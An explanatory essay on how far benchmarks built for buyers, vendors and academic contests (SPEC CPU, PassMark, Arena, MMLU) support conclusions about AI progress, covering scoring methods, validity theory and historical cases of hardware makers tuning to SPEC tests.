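# Using benchmarks made for buyers, marketing and academic contests as evidence about AI progress

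## Who benchmarks are made for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. Computer makers and their customers have compared processors and graphics cards this way for decades, and AI developers now publish benchmark scores with almost every model they release.

The same scores also serve as evidence about AI progress. Forecasters use them to estimate how fast models or chips are improving, and safety analysts use them to judge whether a model has reached a capability that calls for precautions. But most of these tests were made for other audiences, such as laptop buyers or research groups hoping to top a leaderboard. Re-using a benchmark means drawing a conclusion from its scores that its designers did not build it to support. This is common and often unavoidable, because tests for buyers and contests provide some of the only long records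 of performance. Whether it is sound depends a good deal on how the test works and what its makers wanted to give their audience.

### Four kinds of test

SPEC CPU is a set of processor tests from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, a non-profit consortium in which rival firms such as AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA agree on common rules. The edition SPEC (2026) released in May contains 52 test programs, most adapted from real applications such as a compiler and a chess engine.

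PassMark and 3DMark serve consumers. According to PassMark's *CPU Test Information*, the company's software runs eight short processor tests and averages them into one "CPU Mark". The company uses results that users send in along with its own. 3DMark, from the testing company UL Solutions, runs demanding graphics and computing tests to measure how well a computer or phone will play games.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a public website that ranks AI models by votes. A visitor types a question, reads two models' answers, votes for the better one and only then learns which models wrote them.

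Academic question sets are closer to school exams. MMLU gives each model the same multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects and measures the share it answers correctly. Humanity's Last Exam, which is newer and much harder, also marks answers against a key.

### What each audience needs

Buyers need a ranking of the products on sale today, and consumer benchmarks closely match that need. PassMark's *New Laptop CPU Performance* (2026) lists only processors whose first result arrived within the previous 24 months, and Poland's National Science Centre attached that chart to a tender for laptops in April 2026. For graphics cards, PassMark's *Price Performance* (2025) divides each score by the lowest current price at the retailers it follows, and has a separate chart for cards still on the market. UL Solutions keeps its old 3DMark tests available for download but warns in *One benchmark for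 all your hardware* that they "should not be used to benchmark or compare modern hardware". In its guide for product reviewers, UL Solutions explains that new hardware can exceed the range in which an old test produces useful scores. These limits suit buyers, since someone choosing a laptop doesn't need scores for discontinued chips.

Vendors need favourable numbers, and in the 1980s computer makers largely chose their own. *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* describes the confusion that followed. Many makers quoted millions of instructions per second, although an instruction on one design could do more work than one on another. SPEC was founded in 1988 in response, and its members have an obvious reason to police one another. In *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites*, Frédérique Silber-Chaussumier describes engineers from competing firms agreeing on rules that might not put their own company's hardware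 first. She chairs the committee and is hardly neutral, but the arrangement has lasted nearly four decades.

Even under common rules, vendors still had an interest in the results. In September 1992, Brian Case reported in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* that vendors still liked to quote the 1989 version of SPEC's suite because its numbers were usually higher, although SPEC had released a better suite eight months earlier. Some hardware makers went further and tuned products to particular tests. Arena also has vendors as customers. According to its *FAQ*, it supports itself by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, and it lets developers test unreleased models on its users under codenames.

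Researchers running an academic contest need a clear winner under common rules. A fixed question set with an answer key provides one cheaply, and anyone can repeat the measurement. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) attributes the popularity of tests like MMLU to these two advantages. The organisers care most about separating the entrants. Once the leading models all score within a point or two of the maximum, the test no longer separates them clearly, and researchers move on to harder questions, whatever level of knowledge that maximum represents.

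A forecaster, unlike a buyer, needs one scale that stays unchanged over many years. Some practices that keep a benchmark useful to buyers therefore make it less useful for forecasting. SPEC has replaced its processor suite six times since 1989. It retired the 2017 edition in November 2026 and offers no formula for converting that edition's scores to the 2026 edition's, because it considers them different products. SPEC CPU scores also depend by design on the memory and the compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) as well as on the processor. This suits customers buying a whole system but makes the scores harder to use in forecasts about chips. A few measures are designed to track progress over time, such as the research group Epoch AI's index, which puts the results of many AI benchmarks on one scale and lists models by release date.

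A safety analyst needs to know the most a system could do with skilled users, good tools and plenty of time. Benchmark scores for AI models are mostly averages under one standard set-up, which can be far below that maximum. In the votes that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024, the average Arena conversation lasted 1.3 turns, so those votes were unlikely to reveal whether a model could do something dangerous over several hours of work. Processor buyers have the opposite problem and need to discount the scores they see, because PassMark's *Notes on the Graphs* cautions that its ratings represent peak performance, which many ordinary programs never reach.

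### The geometric mean of run-time ratios

SPEC CPU and Arena use two methods to turn raw results into scores. Both methods come up throughout the debate about re-using benchmarks, and both affect which claims the scores can support.

SPEC CPU produces a composite score, meaning one number calculated from the results of several component tests. SPEC first times every program on a reference machine, currently a Lenovo server with a processor from 2019. The tester then times the same programs on the system of interest and divides:

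ratio = time on the reference machine ÷ time on the tested system

In one of SPEC's examples, the reference machine took 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays the board game Othello, and the tested system took 2,956 seconds, so the tested system's ratio is 12.70. The composite is the geometric mean of the n ratios, which is the nth root of their product. The example below shows the calculation for three programs with invented times.

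| Program | Reference machine | System A | A's ratio | System B | B's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 600 s | 300 s | 2 | 200 s | 3 |
| Chess engine | 900 s | 225 s | 4 | 300 s | 3 |
| File compression | 1,200 s | 150 s | 8 | 400 s | 3 |

System A scores 4, the cube root of 64 (2 × 4 × 8). System B scores 3, the cube root of 27. By this measure, A is one third faster.

This kind of average is attractive because the choice of reference machine doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose SPEC had picked a machine that needed 600, 1,800 and 4,800 seconds. A's ratios become 2, 8 and 32, with a geometric mean of 8, and B's become 3, 6 and 12, with a geometric mean of 6. A is still one third faster, because the reference times contribute the same factor to both scores, and that factor cancels when one score is divided by the other. An ordinary average would have put A ahead by 56% with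 the first reference machine and by 100% with the second.

The composite in the table would mislead a buyer who only compiles software. That buyer should choose B, which is 50% faster than A at compiling. Real composite scores can hide wider spreads than this. *The SPEC Benchmarks*, a reference page on the history of the suites, cites a Compaq server with a composite of 405 on the floating-point programs of the 2000 edition. Its ratios on the individual programs ran from 145 to 1,217, on a scale where the reference machine scored 100. SPEC publishes the result for each program next to the composite, so a careful buyer can look up the ones that matter, but forecasts tend to quote only the composite.

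When the composite score is a geometric mean, doubling the speed of any one program in a suite of three multiplies the score by the cube root of 2, a gain of 26%, whether or not customers run anything like that program. The gain from speeding up a single program shrinks as the suite gets larger.

### The Bradley-Terry rating

Arena has no run times to divide. It has a long list of votes, each recording that a user preferred one model's answer to another's, and it converts them into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons from 1952. The model gives every competitor a single number for its strength and assumes that the difference between two numbers fixes the chance that one beats the other. On the scale that Arena publishes, for models with ratings R_A and R_B:

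probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A computer then searches for the set of ratings under which the votes actually cast would have been most probable.

The formula is the same one used in chess's Elo ratings, and Arena began with the Elo system itself. Elo adjusts the ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for players who improve. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the group that then ran the site, explains that the group switched to Bradley-Terry because most models don't change after release and it had the full record of votes, so it could fit all the ratings at once and ignore the order of the games. This made the ratings more stable.

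A gap of 100 points means that users should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. Other gaps convert as follows.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 7 points | 51% |
| 34 points | 55% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

The two smallest gaps come from the real leaderboard. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of the runner-up and 34 ahead of the model in fifteenth place. A user who compared the first and fifteenth models without knowing which was which would prefer the leader's answers only slightly more than half the time.

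These win rates include ties, which LMSYS counted as half a win and half a loss. If 30 comparisons in 100 end in a tie, a rate of 64% means 49 outright wins and 21 losses.

The formula predicts win rates only from the gap between models' ratings, so Arena could add 200 points to every model without changing any prediction. An Arena rating depends on the other models on the list and on who voted, whereas a SPEC score at least refers to a particular machine that somebody could time again.

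### Three conclusions people draw

People use scores like these to conclude that one system is currently better than another, that AI is progressing at a certain rate, or that a system is above or below a level that matters for safety.

Nearly all of the tests described here exist to support claims that one system is currently better than another. SPEC advertises its suites as a tool for server buyers. Processor designers also compare options by running the same programs on simulated chips. UL Solutions' *Welcome to 3DMark* promises a score for comparing "similar systems". Arena heads its main leaderboard with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and exams such as MMLU are used to rank models. These comparisons have relatively few requirements. Both systems must take the same test under the same rules, and the test must resemble what the reader cares about.

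Even so, readers treat Arena's ranking as a broader measure than it is. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), part of a weekly note from the Japanese bank, presents Arena's order as the "Global AI LM Rankings". The bank states that the order is based on users' prompts and votes, but a reader looking for a model for legal research or chemistry learns only which one people like to chat with.

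Measuring the rate of progress requires more of a benchmark, because it involves subtracting scores from different dates. In December 2023 the top model on Arena, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, had a rating of 1,217. The leader in November 2026 had 1,527. The difference is 310 points in just under three years, or about 105 points a year, which the formula converts to an expected win rate of 86% for the newer model. But the two ratings come from separate calculations, with different voters asking different questions and a largely different field of competitors. The November 2026 list still includes the old GPT-4 Turbo, in 284th place, so an analyst would do better to take both ratings from that list. Both would then come from the same calculation, though many of the old model's votes may still date from its own period.

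Saying that a system is above or below some level of danger requires a reference point outside the test. Arena has none because its ratings only measure how models compare with one another. A model could be rated 1,527 in a field of harmless models or in a field of dangerous ones. An exam score doesn't depend on which other models take part, but using it as a danger threshold still requires outside evidence. Someone would have to show that models scoring 90% can do the task that causes concern and that models scoring 80% cannot, even when a skilled user is trying to get them to do it. An exam that researchers wrote to rank one another's models contains no such evidence.

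## What must hold for a score to show progress

When the best score on a benchmark rises from one year to the next, people often conclude that the technology has progressed by a similar amount. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The rise comes from general improvement in the systems, not from tuning to the test.
2. The scale kept its meaning, so a score of 70 stands for the same performance in both years.
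3. The published results fairly represent the systems that exist.
4. The quality that the test measures tracks the one that the conclusion is about.

Any of these can fail while the other three hold. The invented cases below take them in order.

A developer trains its model on thousands of exercises that copy the style of a mathematics test. The model's score on the test rises from 60 to 75, but it still scores 60 on equally hard problems by other writers. The extra 15 points come from familiarity with one test, even though the test hasn't changed, every developer publishes its results, and the forecast is about mathematics.

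Correcting a benchmark's answer key can raise a model's score even though the model hasn't changed. If the organisers of a science quiz find that 10 of the 100 answers in their key are wrong and correct them, a model that had answered all ten correctly moves from 70 to 80. Comparing last year's 70 with this year's 80 would then wrongly suggest that the model had improved.

Ten firms each sell one phone and submit its score on a speed test. Seven phones score 112 and three score 72, so the average is 100. A year later the makers of the three slow phones stop submitting results, and the published average rises to 112 although nobody has released a new phone. If makers of fast phones had dropped out instead, the average would have fallen, so an unrepresentative sample can also hide progress.

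Finally, models could improve from 70% to 85% on a set of new medical exam questions because they know more medicine, but still be as bad as ever at asking patients the right questions. The higher score would then be weak evidence for a forecast about how well AI will diagnose patients.

### Validating a use of a test

Educational testing has dealt with these problems for much longer than AI research has. Its central idea is construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures. The construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as reading ability or, for an AI model, reasoning.

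In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argues that validity belongs to the meaning people give to scores, not to the test itself. He describes two main threats to it. A test can leave out important parts of the construct, as the medical exam did, or something unrelated to the construct can affect the scores. In one of his examples of the second threat, some pupils score too high on a reading test because they already know the passage well. The nearest equivalent in AI is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

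Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this idea into a procedure called the argument-based approach. Whoever wants to use a score writes out every step from the test responses to the conclusion, lists the assumptions behind each step and looks for evidence for or against them. More ambitious claims need more support. Kane also held that showing what a score means does not by itself justify any particular use. An arithmetic test might work well for placing pupils in classes but poorly for predicting who will become a good engineer.

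A test made to market laptops to consumers may still be suitable for forecasting AI progress, but a good record with buyers isn't enough to show that it is. The forecaster has to check the assumptions that the new use depends on.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) carries out such a check on ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Between 2010 and 2015 the reported error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.57%, and many researchers took this as progress in image recognition generally. The paper's evidence supports part of that conclusion. Models that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on other collections of images, and one comparison of 16 models found nearly the same order. But accuracy often dropped sharply on other photographs, so the ImageNet error rates did not hold there. The paper therefore recommends relying on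 ImageNet to rank models and being cautious about absolute error rates.

The premises also have to fit together. Kane compared such an argument to a chain, in which strong evidence for one link cannot make up for weak evidence for another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that well-supported links may not form a chain. Suppose one study finds no contamination in models from 2024, and another finds that scores on a test predict usefulness at work for models from 2026. Both studies may be sound, but nobody has checked the 2026 models for contamination or the 2024 models for usefulness. A claim about progress between those years would need evidence on both questions for both sets of models.

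### What reviews of AI benchmarks found

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) helped start the current criticism of AI benchmarks by arguing that no fixed dataset can measure general ability. Its two main cases were ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks presented by its creators as a test of general language understanding. GLUE's creators had picked the tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues, partly for practical reasons such as licensing and file formats. Raji and colleagues objected that tasks chosen this way don't systematically cover the skills needed to understand a language. They also quoted a January 2021 Microsoft announcement that called beating the human score on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI". Their position paper argues from examples and doesn't estimate how common the problem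 is.

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured something close to re-use by counting how often papers used datasets that another research community had created. It covered 20,747 papers from 133 communities, each working on a task such as face recognition. The median community borrowed datasets 57.8% of the time. The median was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language research. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers tested their systems on data made for that purpose. Koch and colleagues say that borrowing isn't inherently a problem and that sharing datasets has helped the field develop new methods. The study shows that borrowing is common, but it didn't measure how often borrowing led researchers to a wrong conclusion.

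*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review since then. A team of 29 experts read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

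About four in ten benchmarks in the review reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of reuse with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is little evidence of how well it handles larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate. Agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was only moderate, and the review largely leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. A forecaster who uses one of these benchmarks will often have to supply the missing evidence that justifies it, though a missing justification doesn't prove that a test is bad.

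### The case for re-use

The best argument for re-using these benchmarks is that AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares how benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. If most tests partly reflect one general ability, a test built for an academic contest can provide evidence about that ability too. Combined measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index rely on the same reasoning.

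Estimates of how much of the variation between models one common factor explains depend heavily on the tests used. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed scores on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covered a broader set of recent benchmarks, and *CogBattery* (2026) used memory tests and other cognitive tasks that psychologists also give to people.

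| Analysis | Data | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023, models with at least 8 scores | About 50% |
| *CogBattery* | 54 models, cognitive tasks | 39% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable. With only five tests, the largest factor must explain at least a fifth of the variation even if the tests have nothing in common. The statistical methods also differ. Most of these analyses used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that this method, read as a model of common ability, assumes that the individual tests have no measurement error.

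A common factor that explains 40% to 90% of the variation is useful to a forecaster with no better data, but less useful for narrow questions. *DEPART* (2026), a study of models in many languages, found that on reasoning benchmarks a model's result on a particular test typically differed by about 12 percentage points from what its overall strength suggested. Differences in overall strength were typically only about 6 points.

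Some of the correlation may also come from the tests' answer formats. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning ranked models similarly. But a shared answer format, such as multiple choice, predicted a high correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. The argument for re-use is also weaker for safety tests, because benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety quality often disagreed about which models were best.

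Borrowed tests also have the advantage that their makers may have less stake in the forecast. A company that writes a speed test for laptop buyers has no obvious reason to care whether its scores imply fast or slow progress in AI. Researchers who build a test to track progress might favour tasks that make their point, and Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which the top models do badly attract more attention. However, vendors can still influence the scores on a borrowed test, and they have more reason to tune their products to it if it is commercial.

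### Why correlation doesn't establish a trend

Two measures that correlate highly put models in a similar order, but they may rise at different speeds. In the invented example below, the answers to a test leak onto the internet between 2025 and 2026, which adds 15 points to every new model's score.

| | True ability | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | 20, 30, 40 | 20, 30, 40 |
| 2026 models | 20, 30, 40 | 35, 45, 55 |

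Within each year, the correlation between score and ability is exactly 1, so the test ranks the models perfectly. Yet the average score rises by 15 points from 2025 to 2026 while average ability stays the same. Correlation also can't establish an absolute level of ability, since a score of 40 meant an ability of 40 in 2025 but only 25 in 2026.

Using models from many years doesn't solve the problem and can make the correlation look stronger than it is. Recent models do better than early ones at nearly everything, so their scores on almost any two tests will correlate. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Krakauer and Epoch AI both warn about this effect. When Krakauer split the models by period, the share explained by one factor was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for four models from September 2024 onwards.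 Four models are far too few to confirm a decline, but the common factor may be weaker in some periods than in others.

Whether the correlation lasts also depends on its cause. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability drives performance on every task, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work separately on many skills because customers want them all. Today's scores would look much the same under either. But if the contingent explanation is right, a borrowed test tracks general progress only while developers keep working on all those skills. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, much smaller factor in the scores. Anthropic's Claude models scored high on this factor, which combined strength at agentic tasks with relative weakness in vision and advanced mathematics.

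### When an error cancels

A test can be wrong about the level of performance and still right about the growth rate. Suppose a score equals true performance multiplied by some factor k:

score = k × true performance

Growth between two dates is then:

later score ÷ earlier score = (later k ÷ earlier k) × (later performance ÷ earlier performance)

If the ratio of score to true performance is the same at both dates, it cancels out of the growth rate. For example, if a benchmark overstates every chip's speed by 30%, a rise in true speed from 100 to 150 raises the score from 130 to 195, and both grow by 50%. Tuning for the benchmark therefore doesn't distort the growth rate if it inflates scores by the same proportion every year. This can help studies of how quickly graphics cards become cheaper for a given speed.

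If a score equals true performance multiplied by a factor k, it grows at the same rate as true performance only while k stays constant. Suppose true performance grows by 20% a year, but makers get slightly better at tuning for the benchmark and k rises by 3% a year. The score then grows by 23.6% a year, because 1.20 × 1.03 = 1.236.

| Year | True performance | k | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
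| 1 | 120 | 1.03 | 124 |
| 5 | 249 | 1.16 | 288 |
| 10 | 619 | 1.34 | 832 |

After ten years the score is 34% too high. A forecaster who extends the trend in scores would expect a tenfold improvement after 10.9 years, but it would really take 12.6. The same drift distorts a slow trend much more. If true performance grew by only 2% a year, the score would grow by about 5%, two and a half times the real rate.

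k can also change without any change in makers' behaviour. Suppose firm A always inflates its scores by 10% and firm B never does. A leads in the first year with a true performance of 100 and a score of 110. B leads in the second with 120 on both. The best score has risen by 9%, although the best true performance has risen by 20%.

Some constant errors do not cancel, because the formula only covers errors that multiply performance. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 40%, and one that knows 40% will score about 55%. The score grows by only 38% when knowledge doubles. Guessing works the same way in both years but still distorts the growth rate. An analyst who knows the number of options can correct for this, but other fixed errors may be harder to identify.

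It is often unclear what "true performance" means for an AI model, whereas a chip's speed has a natural unit, such as tasks completed per second. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that scoring 6 out of 10 on a maths test instead of 4 doesn't make someone 50% better at maths. Percentage scores also have a ceiling. A model that scores 80% can't double its score however much it improves, so k has to fall as models approach the top. The constant-error argument therefore works better for measures such as run time than for exam scores.

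Researchers can sometimes check for drift by giving old and new systems a fresh version of the test. In 2019 a team did this for ImageNet by collecting new photographs with the original method. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new set, so the original scores overstated performance on new photographs. But the gap was smaller for newer, more accurate models, so the original benchmark had somewhat understated the growth in accuracy on new photographs. The team attributed the gap mainly to subtle differences between the two sets rather than to years of tuning to the original test, which should not have made the gap shrink.

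## Hardware makers who tuned products to the test

Makers of processors and graphics cards have tuned products to benchmarks since at least 1991, and the best-documented cases raised an overall score by roughly 5% to 30%. The inflation rarely stayed constant for long, so it distorted the growth in scores as well as the scores themselves.

### Three ways to raise a score

Suppose a phone maker wants a higher score on a photo-editing benchmark. It could redesign the phone's memory so that nearly every app runs faster, which is general optimisation. It could spend months speeding up the one filter the benchmark uses. This is targeted optimisation, which raises the score on a particular test but helps little or nothing elsewhere. Or it could program the phone to detect the benchmark and process only the part of each photograph that appears on the screen. This is test detection, in which a product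 detects a test and behaves differently than in normal use.

A trend line should include gains from general optimisation, because customers benefit from them, but not gains from optimisation targeted at the benchmark, even though the product still does all the work the benchmark sets. When a product detects the test and skips some of that work, the score may not even measure how fast it performs the benchmark's own task.

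SPEC uses "wide applicability" to distinguish general from targeted optimisation. Under the rules for its 2017 suites, it accepts a technique only if it improves performance for a class of programs larger than the suites themselves (SPEC, 2020). The tester must also be able to credibly claim in public that some class of real applications may benefit. SPEC concedes that an exact line is sometimes hard to draw.

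For the 2026 edition, SPEC wrote a more detailed procedure that bans "benchmark specials", techniques tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that they wouldn't reasonably apply to independently written software. A technique is a benchmark special if it recognises the program by its name or a similar signature, if the compiler contains pieces of the program's code or data, or if it depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. SPEC clears a technique that speeds up at least part of one independent real-world program by more than 1.75%, based on the median of ten runs with the technique and ten without. If a technique meets both the ban and clearance conditions, or neither, SPEC uses its judgement. Adoption by the developers of a community compiler counts in a technique's favour.

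The 1.75% check is not enough for a forecaster. A technique that improves a benchmark score by 30% and one outside program by 2% would pass it, but most of the 30% gain would still be misleading evidence about software in general.

### matrix300 and cache blocking

SPEC's first suite had ten programs, six of which mainly did floating-point arithmetic, the kind used in scientific calculations. One of the six, matrix300, only multiplied matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. SPEC included it to exercise the computer's memory system. According to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a supplement to a computing textbook, the program spent 99% of its time on a single line of code.

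Multiplying two matrices of 300 rows and 300 columns takes 27 million multiplications (300 × 300 × 300). The processor can spend much of the running time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory. It keeps recently used numbers in a small, fast store called the cache, and cache blocking reorders the work to make better use of it. A 64-kilobyte cache, for example, holds about 8,000 numbers of 8 bytes each, while each matrix contains 90,000.

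1. The ordinary method calculates the answer row by row. The first row requires every number in the second matrix, which is 90,000 numbers or 720 kilobytes. They don't fit in the cache, so later numbers push out earlier ones.
2. For the next row, the processor has to fetch the whole second matrix from memory again. Over 300 rows it makes 27 million fetches.
3. With blocking, the program divides each matrix into squares of 50 × 50 numbers. A square takes up 20 kilobytes, so one square from each of the two matrices and one square of the answer fit in the cache together.
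4. The processor does all 125,000 multiplications that involve these squares before it moves on.
5. Each square of the second matrix now has to come from memory only six times, once for each band of 50 rows. That makes 540,000 fetches, one fiftieth as many as before.

The processor does the same number of multiplications either way. A commercial program called KAP could rewrite software this way automatically before compilation, and Case reported that it raised the matrix300 ratio by a factor of five or more. In a geometric mean of ten programs, a fivefold gain on one raises the composite by about 17%.

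| Gain on matrix300 | Effect on the ten-program composite | Effect on the six floating-point programs |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | +17% | +31% |
| Ninefold | +25% | +44% |

*The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* reproduces 1991 results for an IBM Powerstation 550, on which an improved compiler made matrix300 more than nine times as fast. The compiler had almost no effect on eight of the other nine programs. The exception was nasa7, which also gained from blocking. With the improved compiler, the machine ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as SPEC's reference computer, but it ran the other programs only roughly 30 to 140 times as fast.

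Blocking would count as legitimate under SPEC's present criterion of wide applicability, since it helps many programs that work through large tables of numbers. Case called it an important advance in compilers. The fault lay mainly in the suite, which gave a tenth of its weight to one line of code. The criterion applies only to the technique, so it can't rule out a general technique that affects one benchmark far more than ordinary software.

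SPEC dropped matrix300 from the suites it released in January 1992. Case adds that this was partly because some machines now finished the program in under six seconds, and partly because its input numbers were written into the code, which let an aggressive compiler work out most of the answer in advance. SPEC therefore made all the new programs read their input from files.

Case compared results for the same machines on the old and new suites. The floating-point score of IBM's POWERstation 560 fell the most, by 40%, while that of Sun's SPARCstation 2 fell by 17%. Integer scores, which had never included matrix300, changed much less. The largest drop was 11%, for a Hewlett-Packard machine.

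SPEC also added nine floating-point programs and altered some of those it kept, so the 40% doesn't measure the effect of matrix300 alone. Undoing a ninefold gain on one of six programs would lower the composite score by 31%. The larger suite also made tuning for a single program less effective, since a fivefold gain on one of 14 programs raises the composite by only 12%.

In a trend line, matrix300 would cause a step in each maker's results when that maker adopted the new compiler technology. If makers adopted it at different times, the industry average would rise gradually and look like steady progress in hardware. A 31% step adds about 14% a year to measured growth in a two-year series, but only 2.7% a year in a ten-year one.

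SPEC later added "baseline" rules to the 1992 suites, which it describes as an attempt to keep "esoteric compiler technology" out of a generally applicable benchmark. SPEC still applies a version of this idea in its "base" scores, which require the same compiler settings for all programs in a suite that use the same language. Its optional "peak" scores allow separate settings for each program. The base rules would not allow IBM's special settings for matrix300 and nasa7.

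### libquantum and automatic parallelisation

SPEC's 2006 suite had a similar problem with libquantum, a program that simulates a quantum computer. In speed tests, most of the suite's twelve integer programs used only one processor core at a time, so extra cores gave them little help. But libquantum contained a loop that applied the same operation to each item in a long list, and no step depended on the result of another, so a compiler could automatically divide the list among all the cores. On a machine with eight cores, that part of the program could run up to eight times as fast.

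Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, studied SPEC integer results going back to 1995. They found that libquantum's results varied more than those of other programs and were more sensitive to the number of cores. No other program in the suite had a comparable influence on the overall score, but a high libquantum result did not necessarily put a machine at the top of the ranking. Buyers who only wanted to know which machine was faster may therefore have been misled less than analysts who used the scores to measure progress.

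Wang and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts the natural logarithm of a machine's speed score from its core count and whether the tester had used parallel compilation. The coefficient for parallel compilation was 2.20. Because e^2.20 is about 9, this is easy to misread as showing that parallel compilation makes machines nine times as fast.

Tuning libquantum can't explain that, because one program among twelve would have to run about 290 billion times as fast to raise the geometric mean ninefold. Parallel compilation helps some other programs, especially in the 2017 suites, but the main problem is that the equation leaves out time. Machines in the 1995 records had one core on average, so parallel compilation had no other cores to divide the work among. In the records for the 2017 suites, 99.93% of machines used parallel compilation. The coefficient therefore includes much of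 the general improvement in processors over more than two decades. Adding the date as a variable would give a fairer estimate, although parallel compilation and processor performance rose together for so long that their effects would still be hard to separate.

Unlike matrix300, libquantum would make the trend line steeper. If core counts double every two years, libquantum's speed doubles with them, and the other eleven programs gain nothing from the extra cores, then the composite grows by a factor of the twelfth root of 2 every two years. That is about 2.9% a year, on top of any real gain in the speed of each core. Wang and colleagues fitted a trend in which integer speed doubled about every four and a half years up to May 2015, or roughly 16% a year. An extra 2.9 percentage points would be nearly a fifth of that growth.

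Automatic parallelisation is a general technique too, and SPEC still allows it in its 2026 speed tests. SPEC forbids it in the throughput tests, which measure how much work a system completes while running many copies of a program at once. SPEC left libquantum out of the 2017 suites, and Wang and colleagues think the likely reason was its outsized influence.

### Intel's compiler and xalancbmk

In early 2024 SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had gone beyond general optimisation on xalancbmk, one of the ten integer programs in its 2017 suites. The program converts XML documents into web pages and other formats. SPEC added a note to the affected results stating that the compiler had improved this program's performance "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". SPEC wrote that the transformation had "narrow applicability" and that it would publish no more results that used it.

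Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that most of the more than 2,600 annotated results came from servers with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors (Sapphire Rapids). It cites an estimate by the hardware site Phoronix that the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9%. That score is the geometric mean of ten programs' results, so if only one program sped up, it would have to run about 2.4 times as fast to raise the score by that much (1.09^10 = 2.37).

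ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* offers some independent support. It compared a server using the old compiler with one that had slightly newer Intel chips and a compiler without the optimisation. The chips had the same number of cores and almost the same core design, but the newer ones ran at higher clock speeds. As expected, the newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs, but it was markedly slower on xalancbmk. The comparison can't give an exact figure for the optimisation's effect because the servers came from different makers and differed in other ways. ServeTheHome also estimated that the optimisation produced a single-digit percentage gain overall.

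A reader replying to ServeTheHome's article defended the compiler, pointing out that xalancbmk derives from a real application, so similar code might occur in other software and engineers might develop such an optimisation in the ordinary course of their work. This is possible, and SPEC's note doesn't describe the transformation in enough detail for outsiders to check. But SPEC objected to the use of knowledge about the benchmark's own code and data, and that objection applies even though the program derives from real software.

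Often one company did the tuning and another submitted the results. Server makers usually test their own systems, but many use the compiler that the processor's maker supplies. A forecaster can't assume that results are independent of one another just because dozens of firms submitted them.

Tuning one processor generation to a benchmark would put a temporary bump in a trend line. Suppose each of three generations is really 10% faster than the last, and the optimisation adds 9% to the middle generation's score only. Measured growth is about 20% from the first generation to the second and about 1% from the second to the third. An analyst might conclude that progress had sped up and then nearly stopped.

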